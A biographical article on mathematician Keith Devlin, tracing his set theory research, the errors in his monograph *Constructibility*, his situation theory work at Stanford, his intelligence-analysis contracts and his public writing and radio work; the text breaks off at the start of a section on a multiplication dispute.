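# Keith Devlin: his career in mathematics, at Stanford and as a public writer

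## Training in Britain and research in set theory, 1968 to 1987

Keith Devlin (born in Hull, England, in 1947) is a British and American mathematician, now emeritus at Stanford University. He began in set theory, which studies finite and infinite collections and can serve as a foundation for the rest of mathematics. In 1987 he moved to California to work on language, information and reasoning. He also became known as National Public Radio's "Math Guy" and has written more than thirty books, most for general readers.

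*Curriculum Vitae* (2012), by Devlin himself, is the fullest record of his posts and dates most of them to the month. He took a first-class degree in mathematics at King's College London in 1968 and finished a doctoral thesis under the logician Frederick Rowbottom at the University of Bristol by June 1971. The CV gives the thesis title as *Some Weak Versions of Large Cardinal Axioms*, but other biographies give *Some Aspects of Constructibility*, which is close to the title of his first book. They also end his deanship at Saint Mary's College in 2000, while the CV has 2001. The CV is also inconsistent in places. Its opening summary lists him as an assistant professor at Bonn, but its dated career list has "scientific assistant", as does the Encyclopedia.com entry *Devlin, Keith*. The table follows the dated list and leaves out visits of a few weeks.

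| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Milner Scholar | University of Aberdeen |
| Aug–Dec 1972 | Scientific assistant | University of Oslo |
| Jan–Jul 1973 | Temporary lecturer | University of Manchester |
| Aug–Dec 1973 | Scientific assistant | University of Oslo |
| Jan–Jul 1974 | Scientific assistant | University of Heidelberg |
| Aug 1974–Jul 1976 | Scientific assistant | University of Bonn |
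| Sep–Dec 1976 | Assistant professor | University of Toronto |
| Jan 1977–Sep 1987 | Lecturer; reader from August 1979 | University of Lancaster |
| Oct 1987–Jun 1989 | Visiting associate professor | Stanford University |
| Aug 1989–Jun 1993 | Carter Professor and department chair | Colby College, Maine |
| May 1993 to at least 2012 (the CV's summary has 1994–2000) | Consulting professor | University of Pittsburgh |
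| Jul 1993–Jun 2001 | Dean of science | Saint Mary's College of California |
| Jul 1993 to at least 2012 | Senior researcher | Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), Stanford |
| Aug 1999–Aug 2002 | Visiting professor (annual visits) | DUXX business school, Monterrey, Mexico |
| Jul 2001–Aug 2008 | Executive director | CSLI, Stanford |
| Jul 2001–Jul 2009 | Consulting professor of mathematics | Stanford University |
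| Jul 2002 to at least 2012 | Executive committee member | Media X, Stanford |
| Sep 2006–Aug 2008 | Executive committee member | H-STAR Institute, Stanford |
| Sep 2008 to at least 2012 | Executive director | H-STAR Institute, Stanford |
| After 2012 | Emeritus | Stanford University |

### Bristol and the continuum problem

Devlin went to Bristol because of his interest in computers. At school he had spent a summer writing software for British Petroleum on Hull's first digital computer, and on graduating he interviewed at IBM, but its corporate culture put him off. As Devlin recalls in *How a Fields Medal Led to a Mathematical Roller-coaster Journey* (2018), computer science hardly existed as a discipline in 1968. Its one mathematically substantial area was automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines. John Shepherdson, a pioneer of automata theory, chaired the mathematics department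 at Bristol and had gathered a strong group of logicians there.

Within a few months Devlin had switched from computation to axiomatic set theory. He writes in *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?* (2024) that computation was still in a "primitive state" and that a surge of work in set theory outshone it. That work grew out of a discovery Paul Cohen had made at Stanford in 1963.

Cohen's discovery concerned the limits of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows. Devlin's own example is the oldest open question of the field, Georg Cantor's continuum problem: how many real numbers are there? Cantor had shown that infinite sets come in different sizes. The natural numbers have the smallest infinite size, ℵ₀, the next size up is ℵ₁, then ℵ₂, and so on. There are as many real numbers as there are sets of natural numbers, a quantity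 written 2^ℵ₀, and Cantor proved that this is larger than ℵ₀. The continuum hypothesis (CH) puts it at the very next size:

2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁

In 1940 Kurt Gödel described a model of ZFC, a structure in which all the axioms hold, where CH is also true. Nobody can therefore refute CH from ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. Cohen produced a model in which CH is false, so nobody can prove CH from ZFC either, which makes it undecidable in ZFC.

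Cohen's method, forcing, enlarges a given model M. The mathematician describes a new object through finite pieces of information, each of which already belongs to M, and then picks an object "generic" enough to meet every requirement about these pieces that can be stated in M. For CH, each piece answers finitely many questions such as "does the number n belong to the α-th new set?", where α ranges over ℵ₂ labels. The generic object yields ℵ₂ different new sets of natural numbers. The enlargement provably does not reduce the old ℵ₂ to a smaller size, so 2^ℵ₀ is at least ℵ₂ in the new model.

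This gave graduate students an opening. Until then, a mathematician who could neither prove nor disprove a statement had nothing to publish, but now a proof that the statement was undecidable counted as a theorem. In *Proving Unprovability* (2020), Devlin describes the method, which was to search the literature for a statement that had resisted proof for years and try to show that ZFC could not settle it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* that forcing "quickly took over the whole subject of set theory".

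### The constructible universe

Devlin used forcing throughout his early research, but he spent more time on the constructible universe, L, the model Gödel had used for the other half of the problem. Gödel built L in stages, one for each ordinal. The ordinals are the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones (0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω+1, and so on without end).

- Start from nothing: L(0) = ∅.
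- Given a stage L(α), let L(α+1) consist of those subsets of L(α) that a formula can define, where the formula speaks only about members of L(α) and may name finitely many of them.
- At an ordinal λ with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, collect everything so far: L(λ) is the union of all L(α) with α < λ.

L is the union of all the stages. At the finite stages the rule includes every subset, because a formula can define any finite set by listing its members. The rule first excludes subsets when forming L(ω+1). L(ω) is countably infinite and so has uncountably many subsets, but there are only countably many formulas to define them with, so L(ω+1) contains only countably many of them. The remaining constructible sets of natural numbers appear later, and Gödel showed that each appears at some countable stage. There are ℵ₁ countable ordinals, and each infinite stage among them adds only countably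 many sets, so L contains only ℵ₁ sets of natural numbers, and CH therefore holds in L.

The axiom of constructibility, V = L, is the claim that there are no sets besides these. It implies the axiom of choice and the generalised continuum hypothesis, which extends CH to every infinite size. The logician Ronald Jensen proved that it also gives a negative answer to Suslin's problem, the question of whether an ordered line must be the real line if it has no gaps, no endpoints and no uncountable family of separate intervals. The axiom rules out many of the very large infinite numbers that set theorists study. Rowbottom, Devlin's supervisor, worked on "large cardinal" axioms that contradict V = L.

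One can use V = L without believing it. L satisfies ZFC, so ZFC cannot refute anything that follows from V = L. Deriving a statement from the axiom is therefore half of a proof that the statement is undecidable, and it requires no forcing. Devlin presents the axiom this way in his 2020 column, as another way to establish that something is unprovable. In his 2018 column, the only reason he gives for assuming CH is "pure laziness", and he adds that no known evidence supports it. Since V = L implies CH, any good evidence for the axiom would also be evidence for CH. His later account therefore implies that no good evidence is known for V = L, the axiom on which he wrote three books.

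### Two theorems

Devlin's CV lists thirty-five papers in set theory and the neighbouring parts of topology between 1972 and 1984. Many are about infinite trees and about a principle called diamond (◇), which Jensen had isolated while working out the consequences of V = L. Diamond concerns sequences of 0s and 1s with one digit for every countable ordinal, so that each sequence has length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. For each countable ordinal α, diamond provides one guess, fixed in advance, at the first α digits. For any such sequence, the guesses are right at a "stationary" set of ordinals α, meaning a set that meets every closed and unbounded set of countable ordinals.

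Diamond implies CH, because every set of natural numbers must appear among the ℵ₁ guesses. Jensen showed that the converse fails by forcing a model in which CH holds and the answer to Suslin's question is yes, which diamond rules out. Devlin and Håvard Johnsbråten wrote up that work in *The Souslin Problem* (1974).

In 1978 Devlin and Saharon Shelah found how much guessing survives on a weaker assumption. Their paper, "A Weak Version of ◇ Which Follows From 2^ℵ₀ < 2^ℵ₁", asks for one bit at each stage in place of the whole initial segment. Suppose someone fixes a rule F that colours every countable sequence of digits either 0 or 1. Then there is a single list g of predicted colours that works for all sequences f of length ω₁ at once: at a stationary set of stages, the prediction matches the colour of the sequence so far. In symbols, with f↾α for the first α digits of f, the weak diamond principle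 is:

"A Weak Version of ◊ Which Follows from 2^ℵ₀ < 2^ℵ₁", which Devlin published with Saharon Shelah in 1978, introduced the principle now called weak diamond. Under this principle, for every function F that assigns 0 or 1 to each binary sequence of countable length, there is a function g : ω₁ → {0,1} such that, for every f : ω₁ → {0,1}, the set {α < ω₁ : F(f↾α) = g(α)} is stationary. The paper proved that the principle is equivalent to the inequality 2^ℵ₀ < 2^ℵ₁.

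The standard proof is a counting argument. If some rule F defeated every list of predictions, one could recover each of the 2^ℵ₁ sequences of length ω₁ from a countable record, but there are only 2^ℵ₀ such records. The assumption that 2^ℵ₀ < 2^ℵ₁ is also necessary. If the two were equal, the first ω digits of f could encode a sequence of length ω₁, and F could give the α-th digit of that sequence as its colour at stage α. For any g, an f that begins with the code for the opposite of g would then make every prediction from stage ω onwards wrong. The principle and the inequality are therefore equivalent. CH implies the inequality, since ℵ₁ is always smaller than 2^ℵ₁, so part of what Jensen had derived from V = L follows just from a fact about the sizes of infinite sets.

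The other result is Jensen's covering theorem, which concerns how far the universe of all sets can differ from L. "Marginalia to a Theorem of Silver" (1975), a joint paper by Devlin and Jensen in the proceedings of a logic conference at Kiel, contains its first published proof. The theorem involves 0# ("zero sharp"), a set of natural numbers that, if it exists, encodes a complete description of what is true in L and so cannot itself belong to L. If 0# does not exist, then L closely approximates the universe, in the sense that every uncountable set of ordinals is contained in a constructible set of the same size.

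If 0# does not exist, then every uncountable set of ordinals is contained in a constructible set of the same cardinality.

L may not contain X, but it always contains a set of the same size that covers X. This limits Cohen's method of forcing. Let ℵ_ω be the first infinite size above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, and assume that 2^ℵₙ is below ℵ_ω for every finite n. Without 0#, each countable subset of ℵ_ω lies inside a constructible set of size ℵ₁. The generalised continuum hypothesis holds in L, so there are at most ℵ_(ω+1) of these covering sets, and each has fewer than ℵ_ω subsets. ℵ_ω therefore has at most ℵ_(ω+1) countable subsets, which forces 2^ℵ_ω to take its smallest possible value, ℵ_(ω+1). Forcing over L never creates 0#, so it cannot make 2^ℵ_ω any larger under this assumption. Cohen had shown that 2^ℵ₀ can take almost any value, but getting a larger value at ℵ_ω in this case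 requires assuming large cardinals first.

### The 1984 monograph

Devlin wrote for readers at several levels in these years. *Aspects of Constructibility* (1973) was a research monograph, *The Axiom of Constructibility* (1977) was a 98-page guide for mathematicians outside logic, and *Fundamentals of Contemporary Set Theory* (1979) was a textbook. "The Yorkshireman's Guide to Proper Forcing" (1983) explained a later refinement of Cohen's method. The largest of these works, *Constructibility* (1984), has 420 pages and took ten years to prepare. Its first part develops L through the stages above and can be used for a graduate course. The second part covers Jensen's "fine structure", a closer analysis that uses a modified series of stages, the J-hierarchy.

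In his CV, Devlin calls it "the first (now standard) book" on the subject. That description has some outside support. The Association for Symbolic Logic reissued the book with Cambridge University Press in 2016, and a seminar at Utrecht has used it for teaching. The seminar's *Handout 3* sets exercises on the book's base theory and lists, as a second reference, a paper that corrects that theory.

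The trouble lies near the start, where Devlin proposed a system called BS. To prove things about the stages of L uniformly, he wanted a theory weak enough to hold at every limit stage beyond ω, yet strong enough to define what it means for a formula to be true in a given set, since the construction of L depends on definability. BS has the axioms of extensionality, pairing, union, Cartesian product, infinity and foundation, and it allows subsets to be separated out only by "bounded" formulas, whose quantifiers all range over the members of some given set.

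Lee Stanley reviewed the book in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (*Keith J. Devlin. Constructibility*, 1987). According to Adrian Mathias's *Weak Systems of Gandy, Jensen and Devlin* (2005), Stanley pointed out mistakes in this part, reported the set theorist Robert Solovay's judgement that two of its lemmas were false, and asked whether any theory could serve Devlin's purpose. Mathias worked through the section lemma by lemma and found two separate failures.

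One is about addition. Devlin treats formulas as finite strings of symbols. To say that one string is the conjunction of two others, he has to say that its length is the sum of their lengths plus three, and he wrongly claims that a bounded formula can express this. Robin Gandy had proved that a bounded formula can pick out a set of natural numbers only if the set or its complement is finite. If such formulas could express addition, they could also pick out the set of even numbers, which is infinite and has an infinite complement.

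The other, more serious failure is that BS does not guarantee that finite sequences can be collected into a set. To show this, Mathias builds a model from transitive sets (sets that contain all the members of their members), admitting only those with finitely many three-element sets among their members. Every axiom of BS holds in the model. Cartesian products exist in it because ordered pairs consist of one- and two-element sets. But the model contains neither the set of all three-element sets of natural numbers nor the set of all three-term sequences of natural numbers. Devlin's definition of truth in an infinite set needs collections of this kind, so the lemma that BS suffices for the definition is false.

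Mathias repairs the system by adding one axiom, that the finite subsets of any set themselves form a set. He calls the result DS, for "Devlin strengthened". The axiom holds at all the stages Devlin cared about, in both hierarchies. With it, the addition table is a set, the finite sequences from any set form a set, and the definition of truth works. A second system, built on Jensen's "rudimentary" functions, also works, though Devlin had hoped to avoid introducing those so early. Mathias concludes that the errors "are not catastrophic", but says he has not checked the whole book. He leaves to a sequel one important proof in the second part that relies on the false lemma about addition. He confirmed that Devlin's proof of the other lemma fails, but could not confirm Solovay's verdict on the lemma itself. The errors damage the foundation Devlin chose for his exposition, but Gödel's and Jensen's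 theorems about L do not depend on BS, and a student can still learn them from the book with Mathias's paper to hand.

By the time *Constructibility* appeared, Devlin was losing interest in the field. He writes that the easier undecidability results had already been proved, and that from the start of the 1980s the odds of success were no better than in other areas of mathematics. A new doctoral student could mostly expect to prove a minor variant of a known result. Devlin began a column for *The Guardian* in 1983 and published his last set-theory paper in 1984. The next item in his CV, from 1985, is an article on language and network theory for a British Telecom periodical. In 1986 the University of Keele offered him its chair of mathematics, but he stayed at Lancaster for one more year and then left for Stanford to return to the questions about computing that he had dropped at Bristol.

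## Information, reasoning and the Stanford institutes

Devlin left set theory because of a question about everyday reasoning. Classical logic gives an exact account of mathematical proof, but he came to think it fails for ordinary reasoning and communication because it leaves out the context both depend on.

Devlin's *Modeling Real Reasoning* (2009) contrasts formal logic with reasoning outside mathematics. In formal logic, a proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The rules take no account of who supplied a statement or how reliable that person is, though both matter a great deal outside mathematics. Devlin borrows a list of features of everyday reasoning from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the former intelligence analyst Richards Heuer. People work from incomplete and conflicting information, re-examine their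 assumptions, and use knowledge they cannot put into words. A deduction that is justified in one setting may be wrong in another. Devlin writes that formal logic has none of these features. That is fair to classical logic, but Heuer's list is not an argument against every formal system, because by 1980 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were building "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

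### From the Macintosh to CSLI

Devlin's interest in computers revived in 1984, when Apple released the Macintosh. On earlier machines he had typed commands that acted on numbers, which felt like algebra. On the Macintosh he opened and moved things on a screen, and began to ask what those things were. The obvious answer was "information", but he recalls in *How can we picture information?* (2022) that the closer he looked at it, the more it seemed to disappear. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had worked out how many bits a channel can carry, but he deliberately left the meaning of the bits out of his theory.

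Devlin then joined a team at the British technology company Logica that was working on AI with funding from the Alvey Programme, the British government's response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project. He soon left because he already accepted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI. Devlin says he did see promise in language processing and in machines that help people deal with one another. In 1986 he published an article called "Situation Semantics" in a British Telecom periodical and visited the Californian centre where the subject had developed.

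The Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) invited Devlin for a year from 1987, and he stayed for two. Stanford, the Xerox research centre PARC and the research institute SRI had founded CSLI a few years earlier, and a large grant from the System Development Foundation supported its early work. In 1988 the University of Leeds offered Devlin its chair of artificial intelligence, but he did not take it.

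The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry led the research Devlin had come for. In *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), they called the standard view of logic "completely inappropriate" for many of the uses that philosophers and linguists had made of it. They based meaning on regularities between kinds of situation. For example, dark clouds carry information about rain because the two tend to occur together. A school bell carries the information that a lesson is over because the school has adopted that convention. The group at CSLI spent many seminar hours on how a plain remark like "It's raining" produces the right thought in a listener's mind.

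### Situation theory

This programme produced a mathematical framework called situation theory. A situation is a limited part of the world, such as a driveway on a particular morning, a conversation or a database. Information about it comes in units called infons. An infon lists a relation, the objects concerned, usually a place and a time, and a 1 if the relation holds or a 0 if it does not. An infon is true or false only of a particular situation. When an infon σ is true of a situation s, s "supports" σ, written s ⊨ σ.

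One of Devlin's examples is a remark by Alice to Bob: "My car is dirty." Let c be Alice's car, l her driveway and t the time at which she speaks. If s is the situation in the driveway, she is right when

s ⊨ ⟨⟨dirty, c, l, t, 1⟩⟩

If the car is clean, s supports the same infon with a 0 at the end. A situation cannot support both infons, but it may support neither. For example, the situation in Alice's driveway does not determine whether it is raining in Paris. Many semanticists instead use "possible worlds", in which every such question has an answer.

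The sentence alone does not determine the infon, since if Bob said the same words, c would be Bob's car. The analysis therefore needs a second situation, u, in which Alice speaks:

u ⊨ ⟨⟨speaking, Alice, t, 1⟩⟩ ∧ ⟨⟨utters, Alice, "My car is dirty", t, 1⟩⟩

A "constraint" between types of situation connects the two. Let U be the type in which some person utters this sentence, and S the type in which that person's car is dirty at that time. The constraint is U ⇒ S, read "U involves S", and anyone who knows English is familiar with it. Bob recognises that u is of type U, with Alice as the speaker, and infers that there is a situation of type S. The inference is only as reliable as the constraint, which fails if Alice is joking. Bob and Alice need not have identical ideas of what counts as dirty, but their ideas must overlap enough.

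The same pattern covers inferences that involve no language. A hiker who sees smoke classifies the scene as smoky, knows that smoke means fire, and concludes that something is burning. In *A uniform framework for describing and analyzing the modern battlefield*, Devlin (2012) draws this as a square, with the two types along the top and the two situations along the bottom. The reasoner goes up from the first situation to its type, across to the second type by the constraint, and down to the second situation. A driver who stops at a red light follows the same route but brings about the second situation instead of inferring it.

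Devlin coined the word "infon" by analogy with the particles of physics. In the second part of *How Can We Picture Information?* (2022), he concedes that the notion proved to be "of little more than technical use". He now thinks the most significant result of the modelling work at CSLI was arguably a simple diagram of how information flows, built on the same kind of square.

### Three books

*Logic and Information* (1991) took Devlin four years and presents a more developed version of the theory than Barwise and Perry's. American publishers voted it the outstanding book of the year in computer science and data processing.

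Devlin's *Goodbye, Descartes* (1997), written for general readers, follows the attempt to reduce thought to rules, from Aristotle's logic through George Boole's algebra to Noam Chomsky's grammars and logic-based AI. Devlin argues that the attempt had reached its limit, and that its practitioners had inherited from Descartes the idea that one can study the mind apart from the body, other people and the surrounding world. He proposes a "soft mathematics" that would combine formal methods with the descriptive methods of the social sciences. The poor record of logic-based AI supports his claim that classical logic is not enough, but he needed a useful application of situation theory to show that it could supply what is missing.

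Devlin wrote *Language at Work* (1996) with Duska Rosenberg, a sociolinguist and ethnographer who also had a doctorate in computer science. One of their studies examined how a computer company managed field repairs. Staff recorded faults and repairs on a standard form, and an entry that was clear to its writer could mislead a colleague with a different background. Devlin and Rosenberg modelled the form as a link between three situations: the fault, the repair, and the later occasion when somebody read the entry. The reader could learn something from the entry only if constraints connected these situations, and many of these constraints were unwritten working conventions.

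A complete formal description of even a short exchange would be impossibly long, so they began in a stylised form of ordinary English and added formal detail only where it was needed, a technique they called "zooming". They concluded that designers of information systems must consider both the data in a document and the conventions by which people read it. In 2012 Devlin described the study to the US Army as a mathematically precise analysis, but he reported no gain in repair times or costs.

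### Why linguists went elsewhere

Situation theory had a rival in linguistics from the start, because linguists who had events in their theory could already analyze many of the same sentences. Barwise argued in 1981 that a sentence such as "Alice saw Bob leave" reports that Alice saw a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* explains that his argument closely resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's earlier argument that the verb "cause" expresses a relation between events.

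The linguist Angelika Kratzer then offered another way to use situations, treating them as parts of possible worlds. According to the reference article *Situation semantics*, this approach became more widely adopted than Barwise and Perry's. A likely reason is that Kratzer's followers could speak of limited situations and keep the rest of possible-worlds semantics, while adopting Barwise and Perry's approach meant starting again with new basic objects.

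*Situations, constraints and channels*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Logic and Language*, makes a more fundamental criticism. Many semanticists explain a sentence's meaning by giving the conditions under which it is true, and the chapter calls restating such an account in infons "a futile exercise". In the case of Alice's car, the infon alone adds little to "Alice's car is dirty". The constraint that lets Bob learn about her car from her words explains more. The chapter also finds an "explanatory gap" where the theory replaces truth with support. The formula s ⊨ σ records that the driveway makes the infon a fact but does not explain how a part of the world does that.

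Devlin defends the work as "mathematically-based" analysis, which he says is mathematical without being mathematics as people usually understand the word. He considers the results of his collaboration with Rosenberg by far his best mathematical work, although none of them appeared in a mathematics journal. He argues that mathematics mostly has an advisory role in the social sciences, where analysts who have to write their reasoning in a formal framework notice missing steps and hidden assumptions.

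This answers the charge of futility, since a notation can be useful without adding to the theory of truth. It also means that the notation should be judged by how well it works in practice. The uses Devlin lists include work by other researchers, such as Mark Gawron and Stanley Peters on pronouns and Michael Grüninger and Christopher Menzel on a language for specifying manufacturing processes, so the theory had users besides its founders. But a list of uses cannot show that infons worked better than a careful description in plain English would have.

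### Colby, Saint Mary's and the return to Stanford

Devlin did most of this research away from Stanford, while he chaired a department at Colby College and then served as dean of science at Saint Mary's College. As dean he raised $45 million from a single donor for a science centre, which the college completed in 2001. He also raised $1.5 million from the Fletcher Jones Foundation for a chair in biology.

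Funding for situation theory came in much smaller amounts. Devlin lists $25,000 from the System Development Foundation, spread over 1989 to 1994, for work related to CSLI. In 1996 he received $10,000 in US defence research funding to analyse business and engineering processes. The furniture company Steelcase paid the same amount in 1997 for a study of how office layout affects information flow, and the Japanese firm Mitani later paid $40,000 for better methods of choosing suppliers.

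In 2001, the year he returned to Stanford to run CSLI, Devlin co-founded Media X, a programme that linked companies with university research. Member companies funded it, and it gave small "seed" grants to Stanford researchers with early-stage ideas about people and technology. In its 2012–14 report, H-STAR counts fourteen industry partners and more than $3.5 million in research support, shared among over ninety faculty members since 2001.

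Devlin and the education researcher Roy Pea were among the founders of H-STAR, the Human-Sciences and Technologies Advanced Research Institute, in 2006. The institute studied how people use technology and how to design it better. Stanford University's *Bulletin Archive* for 2008–09 lists Devlin and Pea on its executive committee with Valerie Halperin and Byron Reeves, a professor of communication and the institute's director. By then CSLI was one of two centres within H-STAR, and Media X was its programme for industry.

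H-STAR administered grants that faculty won from federal agencies and foundations. Between 2012 and 2014 it managed 34 projects with a combined budget of about $27 million. Its largest undertaking was the LIFE Center, a study of learning in and out of school that Stanford shared with the University of Washington and SRI. The National Science Foundation spent about $47 million on the center over ten years. Stanford covered roughly half of H-STAR's running costs, contributing $200,000 a year, and the institute raised the rest.

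These projects were far removed from situation theory, which appears in none of their 34 titles. Devlin ran the institute but led none of the projects, 28 of which belonged to the Graduate School of Education. H-STAR reported to that school's dean. In a career summary reproduced by the database LittleSis, Devlin puts the institute's research portfolio at about $10 million a year by around 2018, twice the annual awards of 2012–14. By October 2019, according to H-STAR's *Leadership* (2019), Pea was director and Devlin and Reeves had emeritus titles.

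### Intelligence analysis after 2001

Devlin's own research changed direction after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From early 2002 to mid-2006 he worked under contract to the company Veridian on Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD), a Defense Department research programme. The work was unclassified and he never held a security clearance, but the programme's managers asked researchers not to discuss it in public. Devlin described his part in an essay for a forum that Harris (2014) introduced in *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations*.

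Many NIMD teams were building software to search for connections in data. Veridian's team tried to improve the work of human analysts, and it wanted Devlin for his research on context. The model that Devlin published in 2009 adds one element to the notation of situation theory:

s ⊨_{τ₁, τ₂, …} σ

Here σ is a claim, s is its source, and the τs are "indicators", the items in the source that the analyst relies on. If an analyst concludes from a photograph that a convoy is carrying missiles, the photograph is s, and the length of the trucks might be one of the indicators.

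The model has a rule for each step of reasoning. Suppose σ comes from source s, and "if σ then θ" comes from source t. Classical logic allows the conclusion θ at once. In Devlin's version, the analyst must first check that the indicators behind the two premises do not contradict each other. If they are consistent, θ is recorded with both sources and all their indicators, so the analyst can see what the conclusion depends on. If not, the step produces "stop", and the analyst has to re-examine the evidence.

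Devlin's motivating example in *Confronting context effects in Intelligence Analysis* (2008) is how a key piece of information was interpreted in the 2002 American decision to invade Iraq. He also compares intelligence work with internet commerce, since both require people to estimate whom they can trust. In the 2009 paper he blames recent American intelligence failures on a government that ignored or distorted accurate analysis. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Iraq, because a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had themselves been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons.

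Devlin has given two different assessments of his NIMD research. In the 2012 army report, he wrote that the study of situation theory's use in intelligence analysis had "produced positive results". Two years later, in the essay for Harris's forum, he wrote that his main paper from the project did not seem to represent much progress and that he had made no major breakthroughs. He added that NIMD as a whole had failed to find a way to turn vast, unfocused data into something an analyst could act on. The later account deserves more weight because it goes against his interest and he was no longer writing for a sponsor.

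After NIMD, Devlin worked for a naval contractor on systems to process video from surveillance drones, and then for the army. In 2011 the army commissioned a six-month feasibility study on whether situation theory could give specialists a common language for describing a battlefield. Devlin used the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as an example. The presidential order was a constraint, and the soldiers could carry it out correctly only if they had identified the man in front of them. He recommended that the army develop software based on the diagrams, but the study did not include building or testing any.

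Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency made Devlin unwilling to do such work again. He objected on technical grounds that the number of real terrorists is small and roughly constant, so collecting data on more people mainly adds false leads. If a search wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces a thousand false leads among a million people and a hundred thousand among a hundred million. He noted that the Boston Marathon bombers of 2013 had been on watch lists, but so had many others with similar profiles. He thought the NIMD tools could help in deep, court-approved investigations of a few suspects whom human sources had already identified. He wrote that the intelligence services had betrayed the researchers who helped them, that he would not work with the services again as things stood, and that other mathematicians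 should also refuse.

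## Columns, radio, books and teaching ventures

While his research moved from set theory to intelligence analysis, Devlin built a second career explaining mathematics to the public. Most of this work rests on the view that mathematics is a way of thinking, and that calculation was only something people once had to do in order to practise it. The title of his May 2018 column makes the point about calculation. In the annotated index *DEVLIN'S ANGLE POSTS (2018–DATE)*, Devlin explains that software can now carry out any mathematical procedure, so schools and universities should shift their teaching to what he calls mathematical thinking, the reasoning that remains once machines do the calculating. In a 2019 radio interview, WVXU's *NPR Math Guy Keith Devlin On The New Math Skills We Need*, he said that every method he learned at university had become obsolete in his lifetime.

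Devlin made an economic version of the argument in his columns for early 2008, reproduced in *2008 POSTS* (2008). China and India had far more young people who could do routine mathematics than the United States did, so he expected that work to move abroad, as manufacturing had. Americans could still decide which problems were worth solving and make good use of the answers. He wrote that a president or chief executive need not be able to do mathematics but must know what it can do and when to distrust the figures. He proposed that every student be required to take a course on the nature and uses of mathematics to graduate, and that senior professors teach it. He added that he had left Britain after his vice-chancellor, under government pressure to halve the mathematics department, told him the country no longer needed people like him.

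It is less clear whether students can learn to think mathematically without a lot of calculating, and Devlin's answers have varied. In 1998 he published the article "Why We Should Reduce Skills Teaching in the Math Class". Ten years later he suspected that understanding comes only after mastery of technique, as it does in chess. By August 2025 he was proposing activities in mathematical thinking as a supplement to teaching from the basics up. This more modest proposal fits better with cognitive load theory, which he considers very relevant to learning. According to the theory, people can hold only a few new items in mind at once, so a student who must puzzle over each step of a calculation has little attention left for the problem. Software removes the need to calculate just to get an answer, but practice in calculating may still help people learn.

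### From *The Guardian* to Devlin's Angle

In the early 1980s Devlin was frustrated that newspapers covered biology and physics but hardly ever mathematics. In March 1983 he sent a short article to *The Guardian*. The science editor rejected it but liked the style and asked for another, as Devlin (2017) recalls in *How I Became The NPR Math Guy*. The paper printed his second attempt, on the largest known prime number, on 12 May 1983. He believes it began the genre of popular articles about record primes, although American newspapers had widely reported a record that two Californian teenagers set in 1978.

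Later that year *The Guardian* launched a weekly page on personal computing, which included his twice-monthly column, "Micromaths". In his 2017 account, Devlin says the column ended in 1989, but his CV lists 1991. The later date is more plausible, because his collection *All the Math That's Fit to Print* (1994) includes pieces from as late as December 1990. The book reprints 141 articles, on subjects from codes and the digits of π to a method for calculating travel expenses.

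Devlin began working in television in the same year he started the column. He co-wrote *A Mathematical Mystery Tour*, an hour-long documentary that the BBC showed on *Horizon* and American public television showed on *Nova*. He was later a lead adviser on *Life by the Numbers* (1998), a six-part American series, and wrote its companion book.

Devlin's radio role started early in 1995, when National Public Radio's *Weekend Edition* wanted someone to explain Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He talked to the host, Scott Simon, from a studio in California, and listeners wrote in to say they had enjoyed the banter, which the two men never rehearsed. A receptionist at the studio began greeting him as "the math guy", and the producer used the same name on the scheduling board. Simon said in Stanford Magazine's *Entertaining Math* (2003) that the programme had a mathematics slot only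 because of Devlin.

A July 2000 broadcast covered the Archimedes palimpsest, a medieval prayer book written on parchment scraped and reused from an older copy of Archimedes' work. The book had come up for auction two years earlier. NPR's *Math Guy* (2000) billed the parchment as the first clue to the connection between mathematics and science. It holds the only known Greek text of the *Method*, in which Archimedes finds areas and volumes by imagining thin slices of a shape balanced on a lever. Other segments drew on the week's news, including one in June 2011 in which Devlin tried to convey the size of the American national debt, then $14.3 trillion.

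Open Culture's *The Math Guy Radio Archive* (2011) counted 78 segments by that summer, and Devlin counted 94 by March 2017, so the pace had dropped from nearly five a year to about three. He and Simon also performed an extended version on stage at a museum gala in New York in October 2017. The role had ended by March 2025, when the home page *Keith Devlin at STANFORD UNIVERSITY* listed it in the past tense.

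*Devlin's Angle*, his column for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), has lasted longest. He was already editing the association's magazine, *FOCUS*, when the MAA launched a website in December 1995. The column was a regular feature of the site from its first issue, dated January 1996. He wrote 288 posts in the first 25 years, slightly fewer than one a month because some summer columns covered two months. For *A Mathematician's Angle on School Math* (2025), he chose 46 of them related to school mathematics. He explained in a July 2025 column that he meant the book for teachers, most of whom do not read MAA publications.

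The column was still running in January 2026, when Devlin marked its anniversary with *It was thirty years ago today …* (2026). By then the MAA had lost its copies of every column up to July 2011 in a system update. Devlin recreated the missing posts from the files he had submitted, and his personal website now has the complete archive. Recent columns have covered gerrymandering, health statistics and large language models.

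### The multiplication dispute

The column's best-known controversy began in September 2007, when Devlin remarked in passing that he wished teachers would stop telling pupils that multiplication is repeated addition. Teachers wrote to ask what else it could be, and he replied with three columns between June and September 2008.

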